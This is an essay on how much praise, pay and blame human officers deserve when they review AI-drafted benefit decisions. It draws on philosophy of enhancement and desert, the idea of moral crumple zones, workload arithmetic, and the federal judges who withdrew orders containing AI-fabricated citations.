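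Verifying a decision that was already right can still have value. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, note that nobody can earn more praise just by making a task arbitrarily harder. Checking a sum for the fifth time would be arbitrary in this way. But the officer had good reason to read the second claimant's file, because she could not know that the draft was right until she had read it. Catching the problem in the cleaner's case depended on a habit of checking every draft, even though most turn out to be fine.

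Carter and Pritchard quote Bradford's view that standing on a summit has little value in itself, and is worth something only when the climber got there in a difficult way and not by helicopter. An officer might value her own verified judgements for the same reason, whether or not they changed anything. But the agency and the claimants have no stake in her achievement, and need her checks because some of the drafts are wrong.

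Many of these judgements will also be easy. If the first page of the file is a letter from the employer announcing that the factory has closed, the officer can confirm a grant of benefit in a minute. Carter and Pritchard would count that as a weak achievement, and Bradford probably wouldn't count it as one. The reply shows that something in the second approval is the officer's own, but in a routine case it may not be much.

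### Making the system part of the reviewer

Some defenders of enhancement have a more generous answer. They argue that outside help can become part of a person's own ability if she integrates it into her thinking, so that successes with it are hers. Gordon and Dunn give the contrasting case of an archer whose arrow carries a target-detecting robot. The robot guarantees the hit, so the hit is no credit to the archer. They describe three conditions that philosophers have proposed for help to count as integrated:

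- The person has an accurate view of what makes it reliable.
- She is sensitive to the ways it might go wrong.
- She uses it so smoothly that she no longer critically scrutinises it.

All of these take time. Gordon and Dunn think this creates a dilemma for people who take drugs to improve their thinking. If they take a drug regularly, they can integrate it and claim valuable achievements, but they risk tolerance and dependence. If they take it only occasionally, they avoid that risk but can't integrate the drug, so they can't claim the achievements. The dilemma comes from the side effects of current drugs, and Gordon and Dunn suggest that implants and other technology might avoid it.

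The last condition creates a similar problem for reviewers, although an AI draft causes no chemical dependence. An officer who no longer scrutinises the drafts has integrated the system in that sense, but she has also stopped reviewing. If she keeps scrutinising them, she does her job, but the system remains separate from her and its successes are not her achievements. The other two conditions conflict less with reviewing. For example, she can learn that the system tends to miss attached letters or cite repealed rules, which makes her a better checker.

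Even so, the officer would probably not fully integrate the AI's help. Gordon and Willis (2023), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement and the value of achievements*, regard integration as demanding. Depending on the theory, the person must understand reasonably well why the help is reliable, or she and the help must affect each other in a continuing loop, or both. Such a loop is easy to see in Carter and Pritchard's example of surgeons who watch a patient's vital signs on smart glasses while they operate. But a draft arrives finished, and the officer doesn't affect it unless she edits or rejects it.

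*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, by Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, makes a distinction that fits reviewing better, between help that *determines* a result and *facilitative* help, which works only if the person puts in her own effort and thought. Their first example is about moral self-improvement. Alison and Beth are both bad-tempered and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years reforming herself, while Beth takes a pill and instantly ends up with the same character. Gordon and colleagues concede that Beth's improvement is cheapened, because the pill determines the result. One of their examples of facilitative help is a proposed "Socratic" AI that would ask its user questions, supply information and point out gaps in her reasoning. Its designers intend the user to have the "first and last word". If it works as advertised, which Gordon and colleagues treat as an open question,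 the complaint about cheapened achievement is much weaker.

A reviewer of AI drafts makes the final decision, but only after the AI has proposed one. Colorado's tool, which suggests questions and leaves the decision to the official, is closer to the Socratic design. A draft falls between the Socratic design and Beth's pill. It determines the result if the officer signs it without reading it, but it can help her think if she treats it as a proposal to argue with. The same software can therefore make a correct decision less of an achievement for one officer and help another achieve one herself.

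### Achievement in an automated office

The same worry applies to work in general. Danaher and Nyholm open with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became number one. They argue that automation creates *achievement gaps* at work, where people can no longer achieve what they once could. To judge an achievement, they consider the value of what the person produces, how much she causally contributes beyond luck, how much effort or sacrifice her commitment takes, and whether she acts voluntarily. Automation tends to reduce the first three. This loss is almost unavoidable, because people buy machines largely to reduce human effort.

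How much achievement a worker loses depends on the division of labour. Danaher and Nyholm think that people who design something for machines to build keep the most, and that people who maintain the machines or carry out their instructions keep less. A reviewer decides whether to accept the system's reasoning and writing, so although her job sounds like supervision, she doesn't make a plan for the system to carry out. She is still better placed than their example of a warehouse worker who is afraid to leave the route an algorithm has chosen, provided her agency lets her reject drafts in practice.

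One remedy Danaher and Nyholm suggest is to keep a human touch in the product, as when workers in an automated furniture factory carve their own designs into the finished chairs. This would be a bad idea in a benefits office, because an officer who rewords correct drafts to leave her mark on them doesn't help the claimants and has less time for the drafts that are wrong. Danaher and Nyholm also suggest treating the result as a team's achievement, though they worry that this would feel empty to people whose own part had become small.

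Some writers present achievement gaps as the reverse of *responsibility gaps*, which are harms for which nobody seems to qualify for blame. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) reports a critic's reply that the two problems differ in structure. When a decision harms someone, it can seem right to blame somebody even though nobody is a suitable target. This is much less likely with praise for a success. Once we learn that an officer signed the first draft unread, we stop thinking that she deserves praise for the decision, and we don't feel that praise is still due to someone. The critic still counts missed chances to achieve things at work among the problems that automation causes.

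Scripter accepts Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement but finds their thesis about automation ambiguous. The weak version is that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement, and the strong version is that it will leave fewer overall. He accepts the weak version but doubts that anyone has established the strong one, because automation can create opportunities too. In *achievement spread*, a machine takes over a subordinate task, letting less skilled people do better at the main one. His example is a rural doctor who uses an AI diagnostic tool and saves patients who would otherwise have died. In an *achievement swap*, the machine frees time for other worthwhile tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced years of tedious calculation with more interesting work on models.

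Scripter considers the objection that the spread of achievement is an illusion. If a technology let anybody cure any illness with a touch, there would be many more cures, but none would be an achievement. He answers that AI diagnosis is nothing like this, because a doctor still has to choose treatments, operate and look after frightened people.

That answer is less convincing for reviewers. Drafting is also subordinate to the main aim of reaching a correct decision. An inexperienced officer who would be right 90% of the time alone can reach 95% by signing every draft, so the office produces more correct decisions, as Scripter's account of spread requires. But judging the claim was the difficult part of her job, and she has left it to the system. Unlike the doctor, she has no other difficult task to do. Whether any of the extra correct decisions are her achievement depends on whether she checked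 them.

A swap is more promising, because drafts could give officers time to telephone claimants about missing letters or to study the hardest files. Gordon and Willis similarly defend enhancement by arguing that help may make one success less of an achievement but still lead a person to attempt more ambitious things. For them, an attempt's ambition depends partly on how far it goes beyond what the person has done before. Moddy might go on to problems she would never have tried without the drug. But Moddy chooses her own problems, whereas the agency decides what the officer does with the time she saves. If it sends her more drafts, she will have less than the 9.6 minutes she now has for each.

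## Deciding how much praise or reward the reviewer deserves

The officer who read the second claimant's file and approved a draft that was already right may deserve praise, even though she may have achieved little. Desert is what a person is owed because of what she did or is, and a person can deserve something without succeeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes an athlete who trains for years, at some sacrifice, before the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute. She deserved the chance to compete, even though she won nothing. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a racing driver leads until debris on the track makes him crash just short of the finish. The rules don't entitle him to the win, but one could reasonably say he deserved it.

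A claim about desert involves a person, something she deserves, and a fact about her that makes her deserve it, which philosophers call the *desert base*. *Entitlement* depends on rules instead. The officer's contract entitles her to her salary even in a month when she signs every draft without reading it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that people primarily deserve attitudes, such as approval, and that prizes and wages are fitting ways to express them. On this view, a manager might owe the officer some approval for a careful check without owing her a bonus.

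People disagree most about the desert base, which is what makes someone deserve credit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from Michael Boylan in which one person receives a jigsaw that is 80% complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80%. Many people would give the credit to the one who finished, although he did a quarter as much and had no part in the first 80% of his jigsaw. An officer who signs a draft also finishes something that arrived nearly complete. But unlike a jigsaw, which anyone can see is finished, a draft may read well and still be wrong.

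### The desert thesis

Suppose two students, Acheson and Baird, get the top marks in an entrance exam. Acheson took a drug that helped her concentrate, while Baird prepared unusually well. Most people would say that Baird deserves her place more. Douglas (2018), in *Enhancement and desert*, calls the general claim behind this judgement the *desert thesis*. The thesis is that people who succeed using enhancements always or almost always deserve the resulting goods less than similar people who achieve the same success without them.

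He uses "deserve" to mean being worthy of something, and what someone is worthy of can also depend on what an institution is for. Natural speed helps to make a runner worthy of the prize if the race is meant to test speed, but may be irrelevant if the race is meant to test effort. A benefits office is meant to decide claims correctly, so the officer has no reason to make her own work difficult for the sake of it.

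Douglas considers three arguments for the desert thesis. One is the argument from immoral means. Ewart, who wins Olympic gold in figure skating only because he has injured a rival, deserves his medal less than an honest winner would. Similarly, if enhancement is always morally objectionable in some way, people who use it deserve their success less. Douglas replies that someone must first show what is wrong with enhancement, and that would already be an objection to it. The point about desert would only supplement that objection. The argument could apply to the ICML peer reviewers who used language models despite a ban, because they broke a rule, but not to an officer who uses the system her agency gave her.

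The argument from diminished effort is more tempting. Gibbs and Hamilton train equally hard and both run a marathon in just under four hours. Gibbs is gifted and finds it easy, while Hamilton has no talent for running and finds it extremely hard. Hamilton seems more deserving in at least one respect. If enhancements generally reduce effort, perhaps they generally make people less deserving too.

Douglas grants that enhancements reduce effort, but thinks effort makes a person more deserving only if she had a reason to make it. If an easier route is open and there is no more reason to take the harder one, the extra effort is *gratuitous*. He imagines two scientists, Kerr and Lester, who make the same discovery with the same statistical software, but Kerr has asked a colleague to put bugs in her copy as a challenge. Douglas doesn't think Kerr deserves more praise. He suggests that anyone who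 thinks she does may be taking her gratuitous effort as evidence that she would also have made a necessary effort, and that this willingness is what deserves the praise.

Retyping a correct draft is unnecessary work, but an officer needs to read the file because one draft in 20 is wrong and a stranger's income depends on the decision. If she skips the file, we can criticise her for carelessness without first arguing that she deserves less praise or reward.

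The argument from shared responsibility starts from Daniel Tobey's comparison of enhancement to ordering a meal instead of cooking it. The meal may taste better, but it isn't ours. One version of the argument says that the designers of an enhancement take some of the responsibility for a success, which leaves less for the user. Douglas answers that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. If three people rob one shop together and a fourth robs another alone, nobody would punish each of the three only a third as severely as the fourth. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility fit this answer because they can add up to more than 1.

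On another version, the user outsources some of the work, so the success expresses less of her own agency. A Formula One driver with a faster car, for example, needn't train as hard or choose his tactics as well. Douglas replies that good luck can have the same effect. A scientist who happens to work somewhere quiet and inspiring needs to contribute less of her own agency, yet we don't usually think her discoveries are any less hers. Perhaps people keep full responsibility as long as they contribute more than some threshold. Or perhaps they need only executive control over how to use their abilities and the help they receive, as the driver would have if he helped to choose the car's design.

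This reply works less well for AI drafts, because the AI assesses whether a claimant qualifies, which a quiet room doesn't do. Douglas accepts that desert falls when help dramatically reduces what a person contributes, and an officer who signs a draft unread contributes almost nothing. An officer who reads the file probably passes the threshold. It's less clear whether she has executive control, because she decides what happens to each draft but didn't choose the system.

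### No pain, no praise

*Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement* (Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt, 2019) uses two marathon runners to test what it calls the "no pain, no praise" objection, according to which people earn praise by making an unpleasant effort. Jacek and Maurice both find training a huge effort. Jacek forces himself to train, while Maurice takes a drug that makes training less of a burden, and both finish in 2 hours 58 minutes. On this objection, Maurice deserves less praise than Jacek.

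They reply that effort is only one of the things a person can sacrifice. A painter who puts less effort into a masterpiece but works on it for much longer gives up more time. People can even deserve praise for making a task easier. A student who draws up a timetable and removes distractions may find it easier to study, but her planning shows how committed she is.

In place of effort, Maslen and colleagues base praise on a voluntary commitment to a valuable end. The commitment only has to be voluntary enough to count as the person's choice. Beyond that, the amount of praise depends on how much the commitment costs her, how strong it is, and how valuable the end is. In outline:

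praise = (cost + strength of commitment) × value of the end

The value of a person's end multiplies the other factors, so someone who devotes his life to counting blades of grass deserves little or no praise. Maslen and colleagues would judge that value against what the person is capable of achieving, to limit the role of luck. They agree that Maurice, who takes the drug, deserves less praise than Jacek if all else is equal. But he may deserve as much if he trains longer, risks side effects, or takes the drug because he is determined to succeed.

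The officer didn't choose to have help, so she is more like the athletes in another of their examples, whose coach puts the drug in their breakfast. We can't judge the athletes' commitment from their taking the drug, or the officer's from her receiving drafts, but we can learn something about hers from how she uses the drafts. If she notices that the system often misses attached letters and makes herself a checklist, she has made her work easier and probably deserves more praise for it.

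Refusing help can also make someone less praiseworthy. Maslen and colleagues imagine a scientist, John, looking for a treatment for a deadly virus. He could use a calculation tool or do everything by hand, but working by hand carries a greater risk that he fails and hundreds of people die. Even if he succeeded by hand, he would deserve less praise than if he had used the tool. In the earlier example, reviewer A was right 90% of the time alone and 97% with the system, so A would need a very good reason to insist on working without it.

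### What people dislike about smart pills

The philosophers' arguments may not explain why most people object to enhancement. Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016), in *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, analysed answers from 94 Americans who said they had never used drugs to improve their thinking. Each read about Alex, a student who takes "smart pills" while preparing for his exams, and then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements about him and the pills.

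One statement was that Alex deserved praise if he did well, and another was that his success would be a hollow achievement. Two more were that it would be unfair if he did better than classmates who took no pills, and that taking the pills was cheating. The last was that taking such drugs was acceptable. Faber and colleagues averaged the answers about unfairness and cheating into a single measure of unfairness, and reversed the scores for praise and acceptability so that a high score always meant disapproval.

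| Judgement | Mean (1–7) | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs are unacceptable | 4.70 | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| Alex's advantage is unfair | 4.70 | 59.6% | 27.7% |
| His success is hollow | 4.15 | 45.7% | 41.5% |
| He doesn't deserve praise | 3.76 | 33.1% | 51.1% |

About half the participants thought Alex deserved praise. This is compatible with the desert thesis, which is only that he deserves less praise than a student who took no drug. Douglas cites an earlier comparison by Faber's group, in which people judged a success less deserved when the person had taken a drug.

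Unfairness alone explained about 36% of the variation in how unacceptable people found the drugs. Adding the judgements about hollowness and desert raised this to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each of those judgements predicted disapproval on its own, but neither added anything significant once Faber and colleagues accounted for unfairness.

Desert could still matter indirectly, if people think the drugs are unfair because users don't deserve their rewards. Faber and colleagues couldn't rule this out, or the possibility that people first disapprove of the drugs and then call them unfair. The three judgements were also closely correlated, which makes them hard to separate with only 94 participants.

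If the main complaint is unfairness to classmates, much of it disappears in a benefits office where every officer has the same system. But officers who use the system very differently may receive the same reward, which could be unfair in a different way.

### Twenty minutes and a glance

Suppose Ruth and Colin, two officers in the same agency, each receive the same draft, which correctly grants benefit to a hotel porter who has lost his job. Ruth spends twenty minutes comparing it with the file and approves it. Colin glances at it and approves it too. The porter would have received the same money whichever of them had handled the claim.

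Ruth clearly made more effort. How much of it counts depends on what she had reason to check. If a letter on the first page of the file settled the claim, most of her twenty minutes may have been unnecessary, though she did need a minute or two to find the letter.

Judging them by skill might favour Colin. If he has handled thousands of hotel claims, he may notice more in a few seconds than Ruth does in twenty minutes. Maslen and colleagues call such performance "effortful effortlessness", because the person made the effort earlier, in training. But experience couldn't help Colin with a page he didn't open, so his skill earns him praise only if he looked at the places where the draft was likely to be wrong.

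Neither officer improved the outcome, because the draft was already right. But Ruth's check had some expected value before she saw the draft. If she is as good as reviewer A, who removed a net 20 errors from 1,000 drafts, each of her checks adds 0.02 correct decisions on average. Colin's approval adds none if he would have signed anything. By this measure, Ruth deserves a little praise for one check and would deserve much more for a thousand.

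We can also ask whether each officer was ready to intervene. Ruth probably would have rejected the draft if she had found that it was wrong. Colin may sincerely say the same about himself. He could even use Douglas's point about Kerr and say that he would have spent twenty minutes on the draft if it had needed them. But he could only find out whether it needed them by looking. If his glance reliably picks out the drafts that need a full check, he was as ready to intervene as Ruth and deserves similar praise. If he would have signed a wrong draft just as quickly, he deserves very little praise for being willing to reject it.

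Readiness to intervene seems the best of these grounds for praising a reviewer. It explains why Ruth can deserve praise for a check that changed nothing, without rewarding her merely for being slow. It also allows praise for an expert who can judge a draft at a glance. Where managers disapprove of rejections, an officer who stays ready to reject a draft risks their disapproval, and on Maslen and colleagues' account she then deserves more praise.

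### One decision or many

It is hard to judge an officer's readiness to intervene from a single correct draft, and counting the errors she catches is unreliable over short periods. An officer as good as reviewer A has a 3% chance of catching an error in any one draft. With about 50 drafts a day, she would catch nothing on roughly one working day in five, even if she checked every draft properly. A manager who praised only catches would be rewarding her partly for receiving drafts with errors.

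Looking at many decisions also shows how Ruth's care affects other claimants. If she spent twenty minutes on every draft, she would finish 480 of the 1,000 in a 160-hour month and would have to leave the other 520 waiting or sign them unread. In the same month, a colleague could spend half an hour on each of the 270 hardest drafts and two minutes on each of the rest. The colleague would look less careful than Ruth if judged only on the porter's claim, but may well deserve more praise for the whole month's work.

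Maslen and colleagues make a similar point about a scientist who could develop either one vaccine or three with the same total effort. The scientist deserves more praise for developing three, even though each one takes less effort. They think we can judge a single achievement alone, but that we judge the person more accurately if we consider what else that person could have done with the same time and effort.

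Single decisions can still deserve praise. The officer who noticed that the system had used the wrong quarter for the school cleaner's earnings deserves approval for that, even if the rest of her year was ordinary. And a good year wouldn't make a careless signature praiseworthy. Feinberg distinguishes attitudes from rewards. A manager can express approval for one good catch, but pay and promotion usually depend on comparing officers, which requires evidence from many decisions.

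### Paying less because the work is easier

An employer might accept all this and still argue that AI-assisted review should pay less. In Nevada, checking a ruling takes ten to thirty minutes, while writing one can take several hours. If people deserve pay for their effort, a referee seems to deserve less for checking a ruling than for writing one.

Douglas's argument about gratuitous effort isn't a full answer to this, because it concerns people who could have chosen either route, and referees who worked before the system existed had no easier one. Douglas notes that someone might still think a person who uses help deserves less than one who never had access to it. So the employer may have a point about a single ruling.

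The employer's case is weaker over a whole month, because the benefits officer works 160 hours with or without the drafts, and reading a thousand of them closely may be more tiring than writing a smaller number of decisions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a paper on incentives for people who work with AI, argues that if bonuses make a job more mentally demanding, fairness requires adequate pay for those demands. The same should apply if an agency makes the job more demanding by telling its officers to check every draft properly.

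Other people think workers deserve pay for what they produce. On that basis the officer might deserve a raise, because she now finishes more decisions. But the system contributed to those decisions, and her share depends on the baseline, just as reviewer A's contribution could be 2 points or 21. The agency also has to pay the vendor. Its yearly budget is fixed, even if responsibility isn't, so money spent on software isn't available for salaries. That may be a practical reason to hold down her pay, but it doesn't mean she deserves less.

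The objection does apply to Colin if he would sign anything, since his work is easy only because he skips the checking. But a lower rate for everyone would be unfair to Ruth. If the agency paid a fixed sum per decision, Ruth would finish three an hour at twenty minutes each, while Colin could finish 60 at a minute each and earn twenty times as much. It would be fairer to pay less for less checking than to pay less for any work that involves AI.

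Some workers already expect to lose recognition because of AI. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), one healthcare worker said that doctors earn much of their respect by recalling small facts about a patient that their colleagues overlooked. If AI reminded every doctor of these details, patients would benefit, but doctors would no longer earn special respect for a good memory. That particular loss seems fair, since the AI would be remembering the details for them.

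It would be less fair for people to also lose credit for the work they still do themselves. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes journalists who were reluctant to discuss their use of AI with colleagues because it could look like laziness or weak editing. It argues that they should keep the credit for verifying facts, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility. Those tasks are nearly all of what a careful benefits officer does with a draft, so an agency could fairly stop paying her for the writing but not for the checking.

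## Deciding how much blame the reviewer deserves

The system's part in a decision takes some of the credit away from the benefits officer, so one might expect it to take away a similar amount of blame. In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argued that it doesn't. They were writing about people who use text from a large language model, and in outline their argument goes like this:

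1. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must make an effort, show some talent or sacrifice something.
2. To deserve blame for a bad result, a person only needs to have been reckless or negligent, even if she meant no harm.
3. Someone who uses a language model can produce good text with very little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. Someone who uses a language model can still be reckless or negligent.
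5. So using the model makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standard for blame unchanged.

Their co-author John Danaher quotes the published conclusion, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while the standards for blame "remain the same".

Much of this was true before AI. A manager who signs a colleague's memo without reading it earns no credit for it but risks blame if it is wrong. An agency that sends its officers a thousand AI drafts a month just puts them in that position far more often.

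Even when the standard is unchanged, a reviewer's exposure to blame depends on how carefully they check. Ruth, who checked the draft in the hotel porter's case carefully, gets less credit than if she had written the decision herself, but no extra blame. If the draft had been wrong in a way the file didn't show, she wouldn't deserve blame, because she would still have been careful. Colin, if he would have signed anything, deserves no credit when a draft is right and blame when it is wrong, so the asymmetry between credit and blame is much harder on him than on Ruth.

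### When someone else chose the system

A student who takes a pill before an exam has chosen to take it, but the benefits officer had no say in whether her agency bought an AI system. Porsdam Mann and colleagues seem to have considered people like her, since they write that people may deserve blame for harm they cause or allow when "they or their organizations" use language models.

The officer can deserve blame for how she checks and signs drafts, but not for the choice of system, its error rate or the number of drafts in her queue. Similarly, a driver whose delivery company gives her a van with weak brakes isn't at fault for the choice of van. If she keeps a sensible distance and still can't stop in time, the company is to blame for the crash. But if she knows about the brakes and drives right up behind the car in front, she is at fault too.

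Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended in 2023 that nobody use language models for important decisions yet. The models are far better now, but an agency still has to show that its own system is good enough for deciding who gets an income. If it isn't, the fault lies with whoever bought it, even if an officer could have caught some of the mistakes.

The officer can fairly complain that somebody else's decision to use AI has taken away some of her chances to earn credit without protecting her from blame. She can argue for better pay or a better system on that basis, but it doesn't excuse signing drafts unread, because the claimants had no say in the system either. So the asymmetry between credit and blame still holds for a reviewer who didn't choose to use AI, but it applies only to what she did with the drafts.

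### Conditions and excuses

It is fair to blame the officer for a wrong decision only if she had some control over it, knew or could have found out that it was wrong, and had a duty to check for that kind of mistake. If any of these conditions is not met, she has a corresponding excuse.

The reviewer lacked control if she had no power to refuse the draft, for example because the software returns every rejected draft to her queue until she approves it. More often she will be able to refuse but under pressure not to, which excuses her less. If her manager sighs at every rejection, she still has no good reason to let a stranger lose his benefit. If she would lose her job after three rejections, most people would blame her much less, though she could still have told someone outside her office what was happening.

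A reviewer lacked the relevant knowledge if nobody in her place could have seen the mistake. This excuses the officer who refused the warehouse worker, because the doctor's letter wasn't in the file. It doesn't excuse a reviewer who is ignorant only because she didn't look. The excuse can also stop applying as officers learn about a problem. If three claimants in a month win their appeals with letters that the system failed to load, every officer who hears about it has reason to call the next claimant whose file looks incomplete.

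If Colin had handled the warehouse worker's claim and signed the refusal without opening the file, he could truthfully say that reading it would have made no difference. He would still deserve blame for being careless, just as he would if the draft had been right. But it is hard to blame him for the worker's nine weeks without money. If the letter had been on the first page, he would deserve blame for those weeks too, even though he would have behaved the same way. Some people find it unfair that his blame depends on where a letter was. An appraiser can avoid the problem by judging only how he checks, but an investigator can't avoid it because they have to explain the nine weeks.

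The duty to check has limits too. An agency may tell one officer to check the facts and another to check the law, in which case neither is at fault for missing a mistake the other was assigned to catch. An officer also cannot have a duty to do more checking than her hours allow. Lack of time is therefore an excuse, and because an agency can measure time, it can estimate how much it excuses.

### Nine minutes a file

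Suppose meetings and training take up ten of the officer's 160 hours each month. She has 150 hours left for 1,000 files, or nine minutes each. If a proper check takes fifteen minutes, checking every file would take 250 hours. She can properly check only 600 files, and must sign the other 400 unread or leave them waiting.

Suppose also that 50 of the drafts are wrong, that the wrong ones are spread evenly through the pile, and that a proper check catches 60% of them, which was reviewer A's rate. If she signs whatever she hasn't checked, the results are:

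| The officer's month | Files she checks | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|
| She has 250 hours and uses them | 1,000 | 20 |
| She has 150 hours and uses them | 600 | 32 |
| She has 150 hours and uses half | 300 | 41 |

An officer who works all 150 hours sends out 12 more wrong decisions than she would with enough time. She couldn't have prevented those 12 without neglecting other files, so whoever set the quota is to blame for them. If she works only half her hours, she sends out nine more, and those are her own fault. Even with enough time, she would miss 20 errors, and whether she deserves blame for any of them depends on how hard they were to see.

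Blame doesn't divide as neatly as the errors in the calculation. As Douglas argued about the robbers, responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so a manager can be entirely to blame for an impossible quota without making the officer blameless. Her excuse depends on how she uses the time she has. She ought to pick the 600 files where mistakes are most likely or would do most harm, and tell her manager about the other 400. If she ticks a box saying she has read all 1,000, she is to blame for making a false statement, however little time she had.

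If her manager says that nine minutes is enough for a proper check, the agency can test this by giving a few officers as long as they like with a sample of drafts and seeing when they stop finding errors. Nine minutes is less than the lowest estimate from Nevada's officials, so a manager who allows no more should have some evidence that it is enough. The manager also can't claim not to have known, since anyone who knows how long a check takes can multiply that by the number of drafts.

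### Whether better tools bring new duties

Writers on human enhancement have asked whether people who become more capable also become responsible for more. For example, a surgeon near the end of a long operation might have the option of taking a drug to stay alert. It would be hard to insist that she take it, since it may have side effects and she has a say over what goes into her body. But if she takes it and is wide awake, she has less excuse for overlooking a bleeding vessel than if she were half asleep.

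An AI system can change the officer's duties in much the same way, and because it doesn't enter her body, she has less reason to refuse it. If the software highlights wage slips whose dates don't match the draft, an officer who ignores the highlighting has a worse excuse than one who had to spot the mismatch herself.

AI can also add to her duties by making new kinds of mistakes. A judge can usually trust a clerk not to make up a court case, but language models sometimes do. Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude that people who vet generated text need to pay extra attention to it, which they can do only if they know someone used a model. The benefits officer always knows, but a judge reading a clerk's draft may not, so the clerk has a duty to mention it and the judge probably has a duty to ask.

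Taken far enough, this reasoning leads to what the philosopher Emma Gordon calls a "responsibility explosion" in the title of a 2024 paper. Suppose the agency's system lets the officer look up a claimant's tax records, old claims and previous employers with one click. If every new ability created a new duty, the officer would be at fault for missing any mistake those records could have exposed.

Her limited time prevents this. One extra minute on each of 1,000 drafts comes to almost 17 hours, enough for 66 proper checks, which would catch about two errors at the rate in the table. So she has good reason to add the extra minute only if it would catch more than two errors per 1,000 drafts. She has a duty to use a new tool when using it would help claimants more than whatever she would otherwise be doing, and much of what software can show her won't meet that test.

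### The moral crumple zone

Even if the officer has a good excuse, people may blame her because her name is on the decision. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the phrase for a person who had only limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and a relief valve then jammed open. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also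 known for weeks about problems with the pipe. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the handover itself can't be counted as a fault under those rules.

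A benefits agency could create the same problem with a contract. A system that gets one ruling in ten wrong would meet the accuracy requirement in Nevada's contract with Google. If a wrong ruling then reached a worker, the referee who signed it would appear to be the only person who had failed.

Elish doesn't think this happens to every operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. People sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and by the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Early press reports are probably a poor guide to who deserves blame for an accident.

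Elish hand-picked her cases, and they concern how the public and the press assign blame, so they don't show how often operators become crumple zones. Calling someone a crumple zone also doesn't prove that she is innocent. The Three Mile Island operators had misleading information, which is a good excuse. The Air France pilots have a weaker one, since they had enough information and, at first, enough time to recover. Elish replies that the junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. If she is right, part of the blame shifts to the people who trained them and designed their work. Similarly, a benefits officer who has approved drafts for five years may, through no fault of her own, have lost the habit of judging a claim from scratch.

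### Accepting the risks of the role

Someone might reply that the officer accepted the role's risks by taking the job. American aviation law works somewhat like this. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld it, even though computers now do much of the flying.

This is a good argument for accountability. Passengers and claimants need to know who will answer for a decision, and it helps if that person has agreed to beforehand. It is a weaker argument for blame, because agreeing to answer for mistakes doesn't make someone careless. A ship's captain, for example, may have to resign over a collision that no captain could have avoided.

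The aviation rule also gives the pilot "the final authority" over the aircraft. She can turn back or refuse to take off. An officer who can't slow the queue, choose the software or reject drafts without damaging her career has a pilot's responsibility but not the authority. If she took the job before the agency bought the system, she didn't agree to these risks. The reply is much stronger against reviewers who control their own work, and few people have as much control as an American federal judge.

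### The orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

In the summer of 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers found fabrications in it. Both later explained themselves in letters to the federal courts' central office. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate (2025) that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool. Their accounts are very similar:

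| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 30 June 2025, in a securities lawsuit | 20 July 2025, in a challenge to a state law on diversity programmes |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, against the judge's policy | A law clerk |
| Purpose | Legal research | Help with a first draft |
| Review the staff missed out | Several levels, including citation checks | Several levels, including citation checks |
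| What the judge changed | Put a ban on generative AI in writing and tightened review | Had a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached |

The mistakes were easy to spot. Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, listed complaints that Neals's order contained quotations the defendants denied saying, quotations that weren't in the decisions it cited, and wrong outcomes for earlier cases. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that don't appear in the Mississippi law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Anyone who compared Wingate's order with the case file would have noticed.

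It is less clear who approved the orders. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that Wingate signed his, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* describes both orders as ones "that the judges approved". In their letters, the judges themselves say the orders were early drafts that entered the public record by mistake, but neither says who posted the draft or whether he had read it. A judge who signed without reading was careless in the way Colin was. If the staff posted an order without their judge's approval, he is at fault mainly for running an office that allowed it.

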